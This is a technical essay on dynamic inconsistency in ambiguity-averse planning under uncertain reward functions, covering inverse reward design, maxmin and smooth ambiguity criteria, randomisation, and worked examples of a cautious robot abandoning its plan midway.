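# Dynamic inconsistency in ambiguity-averse planning under uncertain rewards

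## Background: planning when the intended reward is uncertain

Dynamic inconsistency occurs when an agent ranks one plan best at the outset but later prefers to depart from it, even though its attitudes have not changed and nothing unexpected has happened. Economists know the problem from the study of ambiguity aversion, which is roughly a dislike of options whose value depends on things nobody can assign firm probabilities to. The problem also arises for an artificial agent that does not know which of several reward functions its designer intended. Such an agent may plan cautiously, either by guarding against the reward function under which a plan does worst or by penalising plans whose value varies across the candidates. Both kinds of caution can lead it to start a plan that it will later want to abandon.

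The model of the environment comes from operations research, and the cautious ways of ranking plans come from the economics of choice under ambiguity. A cautious agent may be inconsistent, may need memory to act optimally, and may have a best plan that is hard to compute. These properties are separate, so establishing one does not show whether the others hold.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent acting step by step in a partly random environment is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a distribution $p_0$ over starting states. In each period the agent observes the current state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The reward function assigns a number $r(s,a)$ to that pair, and the process moves to a next state $s'$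 with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A policy $\pi$ is a complete rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Policies differ in how much information they use. A history-dependent policy can use every state and action so far, a Markov policy only the current state and time step, and a stationary policy only the current state. Each kind can be deterministic, always picking the same action given the same information, or randomised, drawing the action from a probability distribution. Policies that use less information are easier to store. Randomised policies can be awkward to explain, and Grand-Clément gives the example of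 telling a doctor that a random number generator chose the treatment.

Problems that end after a fixed number of steps fit the same framework if each period gets its own copy of the states. The state then includes the period, so a stationary policy in the enlarged problem is a Markov policy in the original one.

When the agent knows the reward function, the theory is simple. Let $v(s)$ be the best return obtainable from state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

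$$v(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big],$$

and a policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal from all starting states at once. A stationary deterministic policy will always do. An agent that stops halfway and solves the problem afresh from wherever it stands will find that the remainder of its old plan is still optimal. This property is dynamic consistency: a plan preferred now is still preferred at every later point it can reach.

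### Where reward hypotheses come from

All of the above takes the reward function as given. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) argues that an agent should treat the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, because designers write with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and there is none where she tests the robot. When the deployed robot encounters lava, her reward function assigns it an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in.

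The inference rests on one assumption, that a designer is likely to write a given reward function to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by the designer's true standard, in the training environment. Suppose the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, for instance the number of cells of each terrain that the robot crosses. Write $w$ for the true weights, $\tilde w$ for the weights Alice wrote down, and $\tilde f$ for the average feature counts that $\tilde w$ produces in training. Bayes' rule then gives

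$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde f)}{Z(w)}\; P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the agent's prior belief, $\beta$ measures how good the agent thinks Alice is at designing rewards, and $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the reward functions she might have written.

Training contained no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde f$ is zero and would have been zero for any reward function Alice wrote. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and $Z(w)$. Given the other weights, reading Alice's reward function doesn't change the agent's belief about lava. She might have meant that lava is fine or that it is ruinous.

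In practice the agent draws a finite sample of weights from this posterior. Each draw is a reward hypothesis, a candidate for the intended reward function that fixes the reward of every state and action. The hypotheses are $r_1,\dots,r_K$, with probabilities $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$. They can include a good approximation of the intended reward only if some weighting of the features gives one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the features were raw colour values, probably no weighting of them would come close to the true reward.

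Because each hypothesis applies a single lava weight to the whole count of lava cells, a hypothesis that makes lava harmful makes it harmful in every cell. Rewards in different states are therefore coupled, meaning that the same hypothesis determines all of them.

Coupling the lava cells' rewards changes the spread of returns but not their average, as an invented example shows. The target is worth 10. The direct route crosses two lava cells, and a detour yields a certain 4 after the penalty for extra travel. With probability 3/4 lava is harmless, and with probability 1/4 each lava cell subtracts 8. Ignoring discounting, the direct route returns either 10 or −6, with an average of 6. If each cell instead had an independent 1/4 chance of being harmful, the average would still be 6, but the variance would fall from 48 to 24, because one cell would often be harmful while the other was harmless.

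Visiting several cells in one plan can also shrink the spread of possible total rewards. Suppose it is uncertain which of two features Alice cared about. Under one hypothesis, cell A gives a reward of 1 and cell B gives 0, and under the other these rewards are swapped. The cells hedge each other, so a plan that visits both gets a total reward of 1 under either hypothesis.

### Averaging over the hypotheses

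The most direct response to a list of hypotheses is to average over them, and a change of variable shows how little this alters the problem. For a policy $\pi$, the occupancy measure $d^{\pi}$ is the discounted expected number of times the policy visits each state-action pair:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Swapping the order of summation in the return, so as to add up pair by pair instead of period by period, gives

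$$R(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \langle r, d^{\pi} \rangle.$$

The policy enters only through $d^{\pi}$, the hypothesis only through $r$, and the return is linear in each.

Grand-Clément derives two further facts about occupancy measures. The first is that the possible ones are exactly the non-negative solutions of a set of linear flow equations, one for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_{a} d(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d(s,a).$$

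The discounted time spent in a state must equal the flow into it. Any solution $d$ to these flow equations comes from a stationary policy, which plays $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_b d(s,b)$ (in states that $d$ never visits, any action will do). So every policy, including one that uses memory, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, and therefore the same expected return under every reward hypothesis. Both facts require known transition probabilities.

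Linearity disposes of the averaging agent in one line:

$$\sum_{k} \mu_k \langle r_k, d^{\pi} \rangle = \Big\langle \sum_{k} \mu_k r_k,\ d^{\pi} \Big\rangle = \langle \bar r, d^{\pi} \rangle.$$

Averaging returns over hypotheses is the same as planning with the mean reward $\bar r$, which is an ordinary decision problem with a known reward function. In the lava case, each lava cell subtracts 2 under $\bar r$, so the direct route scores 6, the detour scores 4, and the agent takes the direct route through the lava.

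This agent is also always dynamically consistent. It observes only states and actions, not rewards, and the transition probabilities are the same under every hypothesis, so nothing it observes can change its beliefs. Its mean reward therefore stays the same throughout, and the Bellman argument applies. The agent would be consistent even if it did receive evidence about the reward. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002), an axiomatic study of ambiguity over time, restates the classical result that an agent whose preferences follow expected utility at every point is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

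Averaging discards the uncertainty. An agent that is sure each lava cell has a reward of −2 will choose the same plans as an agent that thinks the reward is either 0 or −8, with an average of −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection themselves, so they had their robot plan against the worst case in a sample of weights.

### Risk, ambiguity and two cautious rules

This kind of caution differs from ordinary risk aversion. Risk is chance with known probabilities, such as the randomness in the transitions. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right or, here, which hypothesis is right. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) contains the classic demonstration that people treat the two differently. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but for the same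 prize, most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single set of probabilities supports both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and so that black is more likely than red. The pair also violates the sure-thing principle, a central axiom in Leonard Savage's account of rational choice, which says that a prize common to both options (here the prize on yellow) should not affect their ranking. Yet the reasoning behind the choices is easy to follow, because adding yellow to the bet on black means the chance of winning no longer depends on the unknown proportion, while adding it to the bet on red makes the chance depend on it.

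Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that a person with too little information to form one prior entertains a set $C$ of them and judges an option by its minimal expected utility. For an option $f$ and a utility function $u$, the formula is

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP.$$

In a 1989 paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this maxmin preference from axioms. They weaken the standard independence axiom, so that mixing each of two options with a third must preserve their ranking only when the third is constant across states of the world. Hedging has value because they also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

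Maxmin is an extreme attitude. Ellsberg himself described people who do not actually expect the worst but act as though bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, allow for every degree in between. Their decision maker has a belief $\mu$ over the possible probability measures $P$, computes the expected utility of an option under each, and averages after applying an increasing function $\phi$:

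$$V(f) = \int \phi\Big( \int u(f)\, dP \Big)\, d\mu(P).$$

A concave $\phi$ makes the agent ambiguity averse, because a spread in the inner expected utilities then lowers the outer average. If $\phi$ is linear, the formula reduces to expected utility under the averaged probabilities.

The table shows both rules applied to the urn, with a prize worth 10 units of utility. In the smooth column, $\phi$ is the square root, and the two possible compositions, sixty black or sixty yellow, are equally likely.

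| Bet | Expected utility, over all compositions | Maxmin value | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.83 |
| Black | 0 to 6.67 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Red or yellow | 3.33 to 10 | 3.33 | 2.49 |
| Black or yellow | 6.67 | 6.67 | 2.58 |

Both rules reproduce the common choices. Under plain averaging each pair would tie.

The smooth formula is attractive partly because it separates belief ($\mu$) from taste ($\phi$). In the working version of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues object that a larger set $C$ in the maxmin model could mean either that the agent knows less or that it is more averse to ambiguity. Their own derivation, however, relies on preferences over bets about which probability measure is correct, and such bets may be hard to observe. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the formula a foundation in preferences over ordinary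 options, with special attention to the case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities.

Alice's robot knows the probabilities but not the payoffs, the reverse of the urn case. To apply the rules to planning, we therefore replace the inner expected utility with the return $R(\pi, r_k)$. An agent with a maxmin preference ranks policies by $\min_k R(\pi, r_k)$ or, if it rules out some priors over the hypotheses, by the lowest average return under any remaining prior. An agent with a smooth ambiguity preference ranks them by $\sum_k \mu_k\, \phi(R(\pi, r_k))$.

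In the lava problem, the maxmin agent values the direct route at −6 and takes the detour. The smooth agent's decision depends on $\phi$. A convenient choice is $\phi(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}/\alpha$, which Klibanoff and colleagues identify as constant ambiguity aversion, where a larger $\alpha$ means more aversion. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the agent values the direct route the same as a sure return of about 4.7 and takes it. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the equivalent sure return falls to about 0.4, and the agent takes the detour. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the equivalent return approaches −6, the maxmin value.

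The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but the minimum and a curved $\phi$ lack this property, so in general no single reward function can replace the list of hypotheses. Suppose cells A and B are as before, the two hypotheses are equally likely, and a new cell C pays 0.4 under both. Given a choice of A or C alone, the maxmin agent takes C, since A might pay nothing. If its plan already includes B, it prefers A, because A and B together guarantee 1 while C and B guarantee only 0.4. The smooth agent with a square-root $\phi$ makes the same switch. The value of a cell to a cautious agent therefore depends on the rest of the plan, whereas under any fixed reward function the choice between A and C would be the same with or without B.

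## Three places to put the worst case

The maxmin agent described so far calculates a policy's expected return under each hypothesis and then takes the smallest. But "plan for the worst reward" could also mean taking the minimum earlier, before averaging over trajectories, or earlier still, before adding up the rewards along a trajectory. These three methods can lead to different plans and can give the same plan widely different values.

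### Definitions and ordering

A trajectory $\tau = (s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$ is the complete record of states and actions in one run. Under hypothesis $k$, it earns the discounted reward $R_k(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_k(s_t,a_t)$. The return $R(\pi,r_k)$ is the average of $R_k(\tau)$ over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces.

The whole-plan worst case sets one hypothesis against the entire policy:

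$$\max_\pi\ \min_k\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[R_k(\tau)\big].$$

The path-level worst case picks the worst hypothesis separately for each complete trajectory and then averages:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\min_k R_k(\tau)\Big].$$

The step-level worst case picks it separately at every state and action visited:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \min_k r_k(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The whole-plan version is the maxmin preference from the background section. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls it the maximin criterion and describes its solution as the policy with the highest "security level".

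For any policy, moving the minimum inward can only lower the value. To see this, fix a policy $\pi$ and any hypothesis $j$. On every trajectory $\min_k R_k(\tau) \le R_j(\tau)$, so the average of the left side is at most $\mathbb{E}^\pi[R_j(\tau)]$. That holds for every $j$, including the one with the lowest expected return, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\min_k R_k(\tau)\Big] \le \min_k \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[R_k(\tau)\big].$$

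The same argument works inside a single trajectory. At each step $\min_k r_k(s_t,a_t) \le r_j(s_t,a_t)$, and adding up the discounted terms gives

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \min_k r_k(s_t,a_t) \le R_j(\tau)$$

for every $j$, so the sum is at most $\min_k R_k(\tau)$. Averaging over trajectories shows that the step-level value is at most the path-level value. Since every policy's three values come in this order, the three maxima do too.

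The whole-plan and path-level values of a policy are equal when a single hypothesis is worst on every trajectory the policy can produce. The path-level and step-level values are equal when, within each trajectory, a single hypothesis is worst at every step. The lava problem meets both conditions because the hypothesis that lava is harmful never gives a higher reward than its rival. Under all three criteria, the direct route is worth −6 and the detour is worth 4. The criteria differ only when different hypotheses are worst for different parts of a plan. For example, cell A gives a reward of 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, and cell B does the reverse. A plan that visits both cells is worth 1 at the whole-plan and path levels and 0 at the step level.

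A deterministic plan in a deterministic world produces only one trajectory, so there the whole-plan and path-level values coincide. This is why inverse reward design has two formulas where one might expect three. In the appendix to their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose a trajectory $\xi$ directly, given weight vectors $w_i$ sampled from its posterior. With $f$ for the feature counts, their equation 7, the trajectory-wide version, and equation 8, the per-step version, are

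$$\max_\xi \min_i\ w_i^{\top} f(\xi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_{s_t\in\xi} \min_i\ w_i^{\top} f(s_t).$$

Equation 7 is both the whole-plan and the path-level worst case, and equation 8 is the step-level worst case. The paper notes that equation 8 is more conservative because the minimiser can pick a different reward at each time step, which is the step-level inequality just proved. Once the transitions or the plan are random, "trajectory-wide" could mean either the whole-plan or the path-level worst case.

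All of these formulas are sensitive to where the zero point is set under each hypothesis, which an averaging agent can ignore. Adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis doesn't change the averaging agent's choices, but it can change which hypothesis is worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the features of two actions are shifted so that the second action's are all zero. The second action is then worth 0 under every hypothesis, so the cautious agent takes it unless the first is better under all of them. Setting the first action's features to zero instead would favour the first action just as arbitrarily.

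Their remedy is to subtract a reference value from each hypothesis's returns. They consider the value of the starting state, the value of the average feature counts from training, and a logarithmic total over all trajectories that roughly measures how much reward the environment offers under that hypothesis. Minimax regret, the alternative in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, has a similar effect because it penalises a policy under a hypothesis only if another policy would do better under it.

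### Splitting 5, 3 and 3

A small invented example distinguishes all three criteria. An agent makes three choices in a row, worth 5, 3 and 3, and assigns each amount to hypothesis A or hypothesis B. Each amount counts in full if its hypothesis is true and counts for nothing otherwise. For instance, a robot might plant beds of 5, 3 and 3 square metres without knowing whether Alice wants herbs (A) or flowers (B). There is no discounting, and nothing is random except any coins the robot tosses.

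| Plan | Whole-plan | Path-level | Step-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 5 and one 3 to A, the other 3 to B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The 5 to A, both 3s to B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A fresh fair coin at each choice | 5.5 | 2.75 | 0 |
| One fair coin decides which hypothesis gets the 5; the other gets both 3s | 5.5 | 5 | 0 |

The agent's returns under A and B always add up to 11, so the smaller expected return cannot exceed 5.5. Tossing a fair coin at each choice reaches that bound, because the expected return is then 2.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5.5 under either hypothesis. A deterministic plan can guarantee at most 5, because the most even way to split rewards of 5, 3 and 3 between the two hypotheses is 5 and 6.

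The path-level value of a policy is an average over its trajectories. No trajectory scores more than 5, so the best path-level value is 5, and the agent gets it without any coin. Fresh coins lower the value to 2.75, because two of their eight equally likely trajectories score 0, four score 3 and two score 5.

When the worst case is taken at each step, every choice yields no reward under one of the hypotheses, so every step and every plan scores 0. The criterion therefore gives the agent no reason to split the beds.

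Gains under one hypothesis can offset losses under another across the steps of one trajectory, as when the 5 goes to A and the two 3s go to B, or across trajectories, as when heads favours A and tails favours B. The whole-plan criterion counts both kinds of offset, the path-level criterion counts only those within a trajectory, and the step-level criterion counts neither. A coin creates offsets across trajectories, so it raises the best achievable value only at the whole-plan level. Chance in the environment has the same effect, even if the agent tosses no coin. If the environment sends the agent to cell A or cell B with equal probability, the whole-plan value is 0.5 and the path-level value is 0.

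The two coin plans in the table have the same occupancy measure, because both send each amount to A exactly half the time. Since a policy's expected returns depend only on its occupancy measure, the whole-plan criterion cannot tell them apart. The path-level criterion can, because it depends on which choices occur together in one run. The linked plan keeps the full 5.5 and never splits the beds worse than 5 against 6, but the robot has to remember how its coin fell. (This dependence on whole trajectories also makes path-level problems harder to compute.)

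### When a coin is a hedge

An averaging agent never gains by randomising. The value of a randomised plan is the average of the values of the plans it randomises over, so at least one of them must be at least as good. For one-off decisions, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann likewise give conditions in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* under which a deterministic decision is optimal if there is no ambiguity about the probabilities.

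When the worst case is taken over the whole plan, randomizing can be essential. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 per period under one reward function, action 2 earns 1 per period under the other, and all other rewards are zero. A policy that plays action 1 with probability $x$ in every period has a worst-case return of $\min\{x, 1-x\}/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero for either fixed action and highest at $x = 1/2$. Randomizing can also be essential when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) contains an example in which no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement over a baseline policy, while an even mixture of two actions guarantees an improvement of 1/2.

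Whether tossing a coin helps a decision maker depends on the order of events. The statistician Abraham Wald was the first to treat a minimax problem as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature, which picks the unknown quantity to hurt the decision maker. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, use this game to explain when randomising helps. The best rule is often a random one if nature must move without knowing how the coin landed, but if nature moves after seeing the coin, "any incentive to randomize is gone".

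The three criteria correspond to three versions of this game. In the whole-plan version, nature knows the policy and commits to one reward function before the first step. In the path-level version, nature picks one reward function after seeing the complete trajectory. In the step-level version, nature picks a new reward function at each step, after seeing the state and the action.

In his treatment of transition probabilities that change over time, Grand-Clément distinguishes an adversary who moves after seeing the action from one who sees only the state. The same distinction applies to rewards. Suppose nature picks a new hypothesis for each of the three beds but has to do so before the robot's coin lands. A fair coin then guarantees half of each amount, 5.5 in all. So in this example the coin loses its value because nature sees the action before choosing, and not merely because nature can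 switch hypotheses.

Economists have argued over the same point for decades. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin to criticise the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem. *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2022) presents his argument with an urn of ten balls, black and yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on either colour pays 1 if it wins, and a lottery pays slightly less than 1 with probability one half. An ambiguity-averse person may prefer the lottery to both bets. But someone who flips a coin and bets on black after heads and yellow after tails wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. Since this pays more than the lottery, Raiffa held that nobody should choose the lottery. Bade points out that the argument works only for someone who sticks to the plan after seeing the coin land. After heads, the person holds a plain bet on black and has learned nothing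 about the urn, so they may still prefer the lottery.

Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies to Raiffa that the timing of the randomisation is crucial. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, build timing into their model. Randomising after the state of the world is fixed hedges by evening out payoffs across states, whereas randomising before then leaves the person holding one ambiguous bet or the other. If the set of priors stays fixed, their formula gives a coin toss made beforehand a value equal to the average of the two bets' worst cases, as in the path-level criterion. The worst case of a mixture made afterwards is the minimum of the bets' average, as in the whole-plan criterion.

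Their decision maker may even dislike the early coin. Someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing might prefer to bet on one city's temperature rather than let a coin choose the city, because the coin makes both unfamiliar temperatures relevant. In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ke and Zhang (2020) allow for an intermediate case, in which nature chooses a set of priors before the person moves and one prior from that set afterwards. Randomising may then remove part of the effect of ambiguity.

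### Which assumption fits a fixed intention

Researchers on multi-objective planning, where each outcome has several kinds of reward, face the same choice of placement. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) describe three places to apply a non-linear utility function: the vector of expected returns, the return vector of each trajectory, and the reward vector at each step. If the utility function is the minimum and there is one objective per hypothesis, these give the whole-plan, path-level and step-level criteria respectively. They advise matching the placement to the timescale on which harm occurs. Staff who handle toxic substances, for example, can be harmed by the dose in a single day, the total over a month or the long-run average, and they argue that a responsible employer should attend to all three at once.

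*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) offers a related rule of thumb. Applying the utility function to expected returns suits a policy that the same user will run many times, because good and bad runs even out. Applying it to each run is better for a policy that runs only a few times, or for a different user each time. In the survey's example, one policy averages 50% more than its rival on both objectives, yet every run has a utility of zero.

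This rule does not carry over directly to uncertain rewards. The employer cares about every worker's dose, whereas Alice wants either herbs or flowers. Inverse reward design likewise assumes one true reward function, which the designer has in mind before the robot starts. Alice's intention does not depend on how the robot's coin lands or change from one bed to the next. Only the whole-plan version of the game has these properties. The fresh-coin plan has an expected return of 5.5 whether Alice wants herbs or flowers, so the path-level figure of 2.75 is not the plan's expected return under either hypothesis or any average of the two.

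An expected return doesn't guarantee the result of a single run, and with fresh coins there is a one-in-eight chance that every bed ends up with the wrong plants. This is a drawback, but it concerns risk, since the robot knows the exact odds of its own coin. If Alice dislikes such gambles, the robot can use the linked coin, which has the same expected return and never leaves her with less than 5.

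The path-level and step-level values are still useful as lower bounds, since by the ordering above neither can exceed what a policy guarantees at the whole-plan level. The step-level version is also convenient because $\min_k r_k(s,a)$ is an ordinary reward function that standard planning methods can handle, and it did better than the trajectory-wide version in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison. But a policy that is optimal by the step-level criterion may guarantee no reward. For example, filling all three beds with herbs is optimal by that criterion but earns nothing if Alice wanted flowers.

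## How a cautious plan comes to be abandoned midway

An agent that ranks policies by their worst case over the whole plan carries out its chosen policy one step at a time. It may follow the policy to the end, or it may stop along the way and solve the rest of the problem afresh. An averaging agent does equally well either way, but a maxmin agent may not, even if it learns nothing about what Alice wants.

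### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

Suppose an agent ranks a policy $\pi$ best at the start. The agent is dynamically consistent if, after every history $h$ (a record of states and actions so far) that has positive probability under $\pi$, it still ranks the remainder of $\pi$ best among the available continuations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a condition of this kind the most popular formulation in the literature. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, describes dynamic consistency as agreement between someone's preferences over contingent plans and their preferences in the contingencies they planned for.

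Other authors state the condition for complete rankings and reason from later rankings to earlier ones. Epstein and Schneider's axiom concerns two plans that are identical up to now. If the agent will rank the first at least as high as the second next period whatever happens, it must already do so now. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, distinguish this condition from what they call time consistency, which requires a decision rule to be optimal before an observation exactly when it is optimal afterwards. Neither property implies the other in general, but the two main examples below violate both.

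Consequentialism has a narrower meaning here than in ethics. A consequentialist agent looks only at what can still happen, and ignores past rewards and branches not taken. Epstein and Schneider express this as an axiom too, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two plans that coincide from now on in every state it still considers possible. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, summarise how Machina (1989) describes such an agent in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. The agent snips the decision tree at the current point, throws the rest away and applies its original preferences to the branches that remain.

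A maxmin agent that snips keeps the same list of hypotheses and the same rule. If $V_k(\sigma)$ is the expected return of a continuation $\sigma$ under hypothesis $k$, counting only rewards from now on, the agent solves

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \min_k\ V_k(\sigma).$$

### Branches not taken

Suppose again that Alice wants either herbs (A) or flowers (B). A fair coin flip decides which of two greenhouse rooms her robot will work in. In room 1, the robot plants two square metres of herbs, for a reward of 2 under A and 0 under B. In room 2, it can leave everything alone, for a reward of 0, or it can gamble by digging up a square metre of herbs and planting flowers there, for a reward of −1 under A and +1 under B.

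If the robot plans to gamble in room 2, its expected return is $\tfrac12(2) + \tfrac12(-1) = \tfrac12$ under A and $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(1) = \tfrac12$ under B. If it plans to decline, it expects 1 under A and 0 under B.

| Choice in room 2 | Return from the start (A, B) | Guarantee from the start | Return from room 2 on (A, B) | Guarantee from room 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | ½, ½ | ½ | −1, 1 | −1 |
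| Decline | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The robot therefore plans to gamble. Randomizing would not help, since gambling with probability $q$ guarantees only $q/2$. But if it arrives in room 2 and snips, gambling might now lose 1 and declining loses nothing, so it declines. An agent that behaves this way is guaranteed only 0 from the start, because if Alice wants flowers she gets none in either room.

The gamble was attractive because it gives a reward under B, where room 1 gives none, and because room 1's reward under A is larger than the gamble's loss there. Once the robot is in room 2, it no longer counts room 1's reward, so it rejects the gamble it had planned to take. A smooth agent that thinks A and B are equally likely makes the same reversal for any strictly concave $\phi$.

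A consequentialist could not avoid this inconsistency by using a different rule in room 2. In a second version of the problem, room 1 pays 0 under A and 2 under B, so the gamble is no longer a hedge. Planning to gamble yields −½ under A, while planning to decline guarantees at least 0, so the best plan is to decline. Room 2 and everything that can follow it are the same in both versions. A consequentialist therefore makes the same choice there in both, and departs from the best plan in one of them. Halpern and Leung make this argument with a pair of decision trees for agents that minimise regret. Rules that keep an agent to its plan, such as those of Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, must therefore depend on more than the remaining branches.

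### A forgotten past

The second way to break a plan does not require a chance event. The robot has already planted two square metres of herbs, so it has collected 2 under A and 0 under B, written (2, 0). It has one more choice, between options X and Y. Option X is two square metres of flowers, worth (0, 2). Option Y is one square metre of lavender, which Alice would count as either a herb or a flower, so it is worth (1, 1).

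The robot made its plan by comparing total rewards. Herbs followed by X give (2, 2), which guarantees 2, while herbs followed by Y give (3, 1), which guarantees 1, so it planned on X. If it now starts afresh, it compares only the remaining rewards, (0, 2) for X and (1, 1) for Y. X might be worth nothing and Y is certain to be worth 1, so it plants lavender (Y), and its guaranteed total falls from 2 to 1.

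The same thing happens with the beds of 5, 3 and 3 square metres from the previous section. A robot without a coin puts herbs in the largest bed and plans flowers for the other two, which guarantees 5. If it forgets the first bed after planting it, its best plan for the other two is one bed of each. That guarantees 3 of the remaining 6, but it lowers the overall guarantee from 5 to 3.

Both failures follow from one formula. Suppose the agent reaches history $h$ with probability $p$ under its plan and continues from there with $\sigma$. Its return under hypothesis $k$, counted from the start, is

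$$R(\pi, r_k) = p\,V_k(\sigma) + b_k,$$

with $V_k$ now discounted back to the start. The term $b_k$ collects everything that $\sigma$ cannot change, namely the rewards collected on the way to $h$ (weighted by $p$) and the expected rewards of all the other branches. At the start, the agent picks $\sigma$ to maximise $\min_k\,[\,p\,V_k(\sigma) + b_k\,]$. After snipping, it maximises $\min_k V_k(\sigma)$. In the two-room problem, $p$ is ½ and $b$ is (1, 0), all of it from room 1. In the lavender problem, $p$ is 1 and $b$ is (2, 0), all of it from the past.

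If $b_k$ is the same under every hypothesis, it shifts every option's minimum equally and the agent keeps its plan. The agent can abandon its plan when $b_k$ varies with $k$, because the best continuation is then one that does well where $b_k$ is low. An averaging agent never abandons its plan for this reason, because averaging over the hypotheses turns $b_k$ into a constant.

The other two placements of the worst case leave out part or all of $b$ from the beginning. A path-level agent scores each trajectory separately, without considering other branches, so it plans from the outset to decline in room 2. It can still ignore its past and switch from X to Y. A step-level agent ignores both kinds of offset even when it first plans, so it chooses lavender and declines the gamble from the start, and never changes its plan. However, its guarantee is only 1 instead of 2 in the first case and 0 instead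 of ½ in the second.

Neither of the whole-plan agent's plans requires memory, because "gamble in room 2" and "plant flowers in the last bed" are both rules about the current state. An agent that stored the policy and followed it would keep its guarantee. The problems are small enough to solve by hand, so computational difficulty does not explain the inconsistency.

### Resetting the zero point

Designers can unintentionally make a robot disregard its past. Maxmin choices depend on where each hypothesis sets its zero, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider one remedy, giving the initial state a value of zero under every hypothesis. They like that this makes a robot with very uncertain rewards try to stay where it is.

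Their formula selects a complete trajectory at the outset, so it sets the zero point only once. A robot that replans after every step, treating its current state as the initial state, resets the zero point each time. Suppose each hypothesis scores the garden as it stands. The untouched garden scores (0, 0), the garden with herbs scores (2, 0), and the finished garden scores (2, 2) with flowers or (3, 1) with lavender. Flowers are better when measured from the original zero point. But when the robot replans after planting the herbs, it subtracts (2, 0) from every score. The finished garden now scores (0, 2) with flowers and (1, 1) with lavender, so the robot plants lavender.

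Keeping the original zero would prevent this failure but not the one in room 2, because the robot arrives there having collected (0, 0) and so has no earlier reward to forget.

Minimax regret also uses a baseline that can change, and the exam example in Halpern and Leung isolates the effect of that change. A student has two days before an exam that may be easy or hard. She can study on both days, play and then study, or play on both days. Her regret is the best payoff any of these plans would have given her in that kind of exam, minus the payoff she got. The payoffs below are invented to satisfy Halpern and Leung's conditions.

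| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Worst regret, first day | Worst regret, second day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 8 | 6 | no longer available |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Play both days | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

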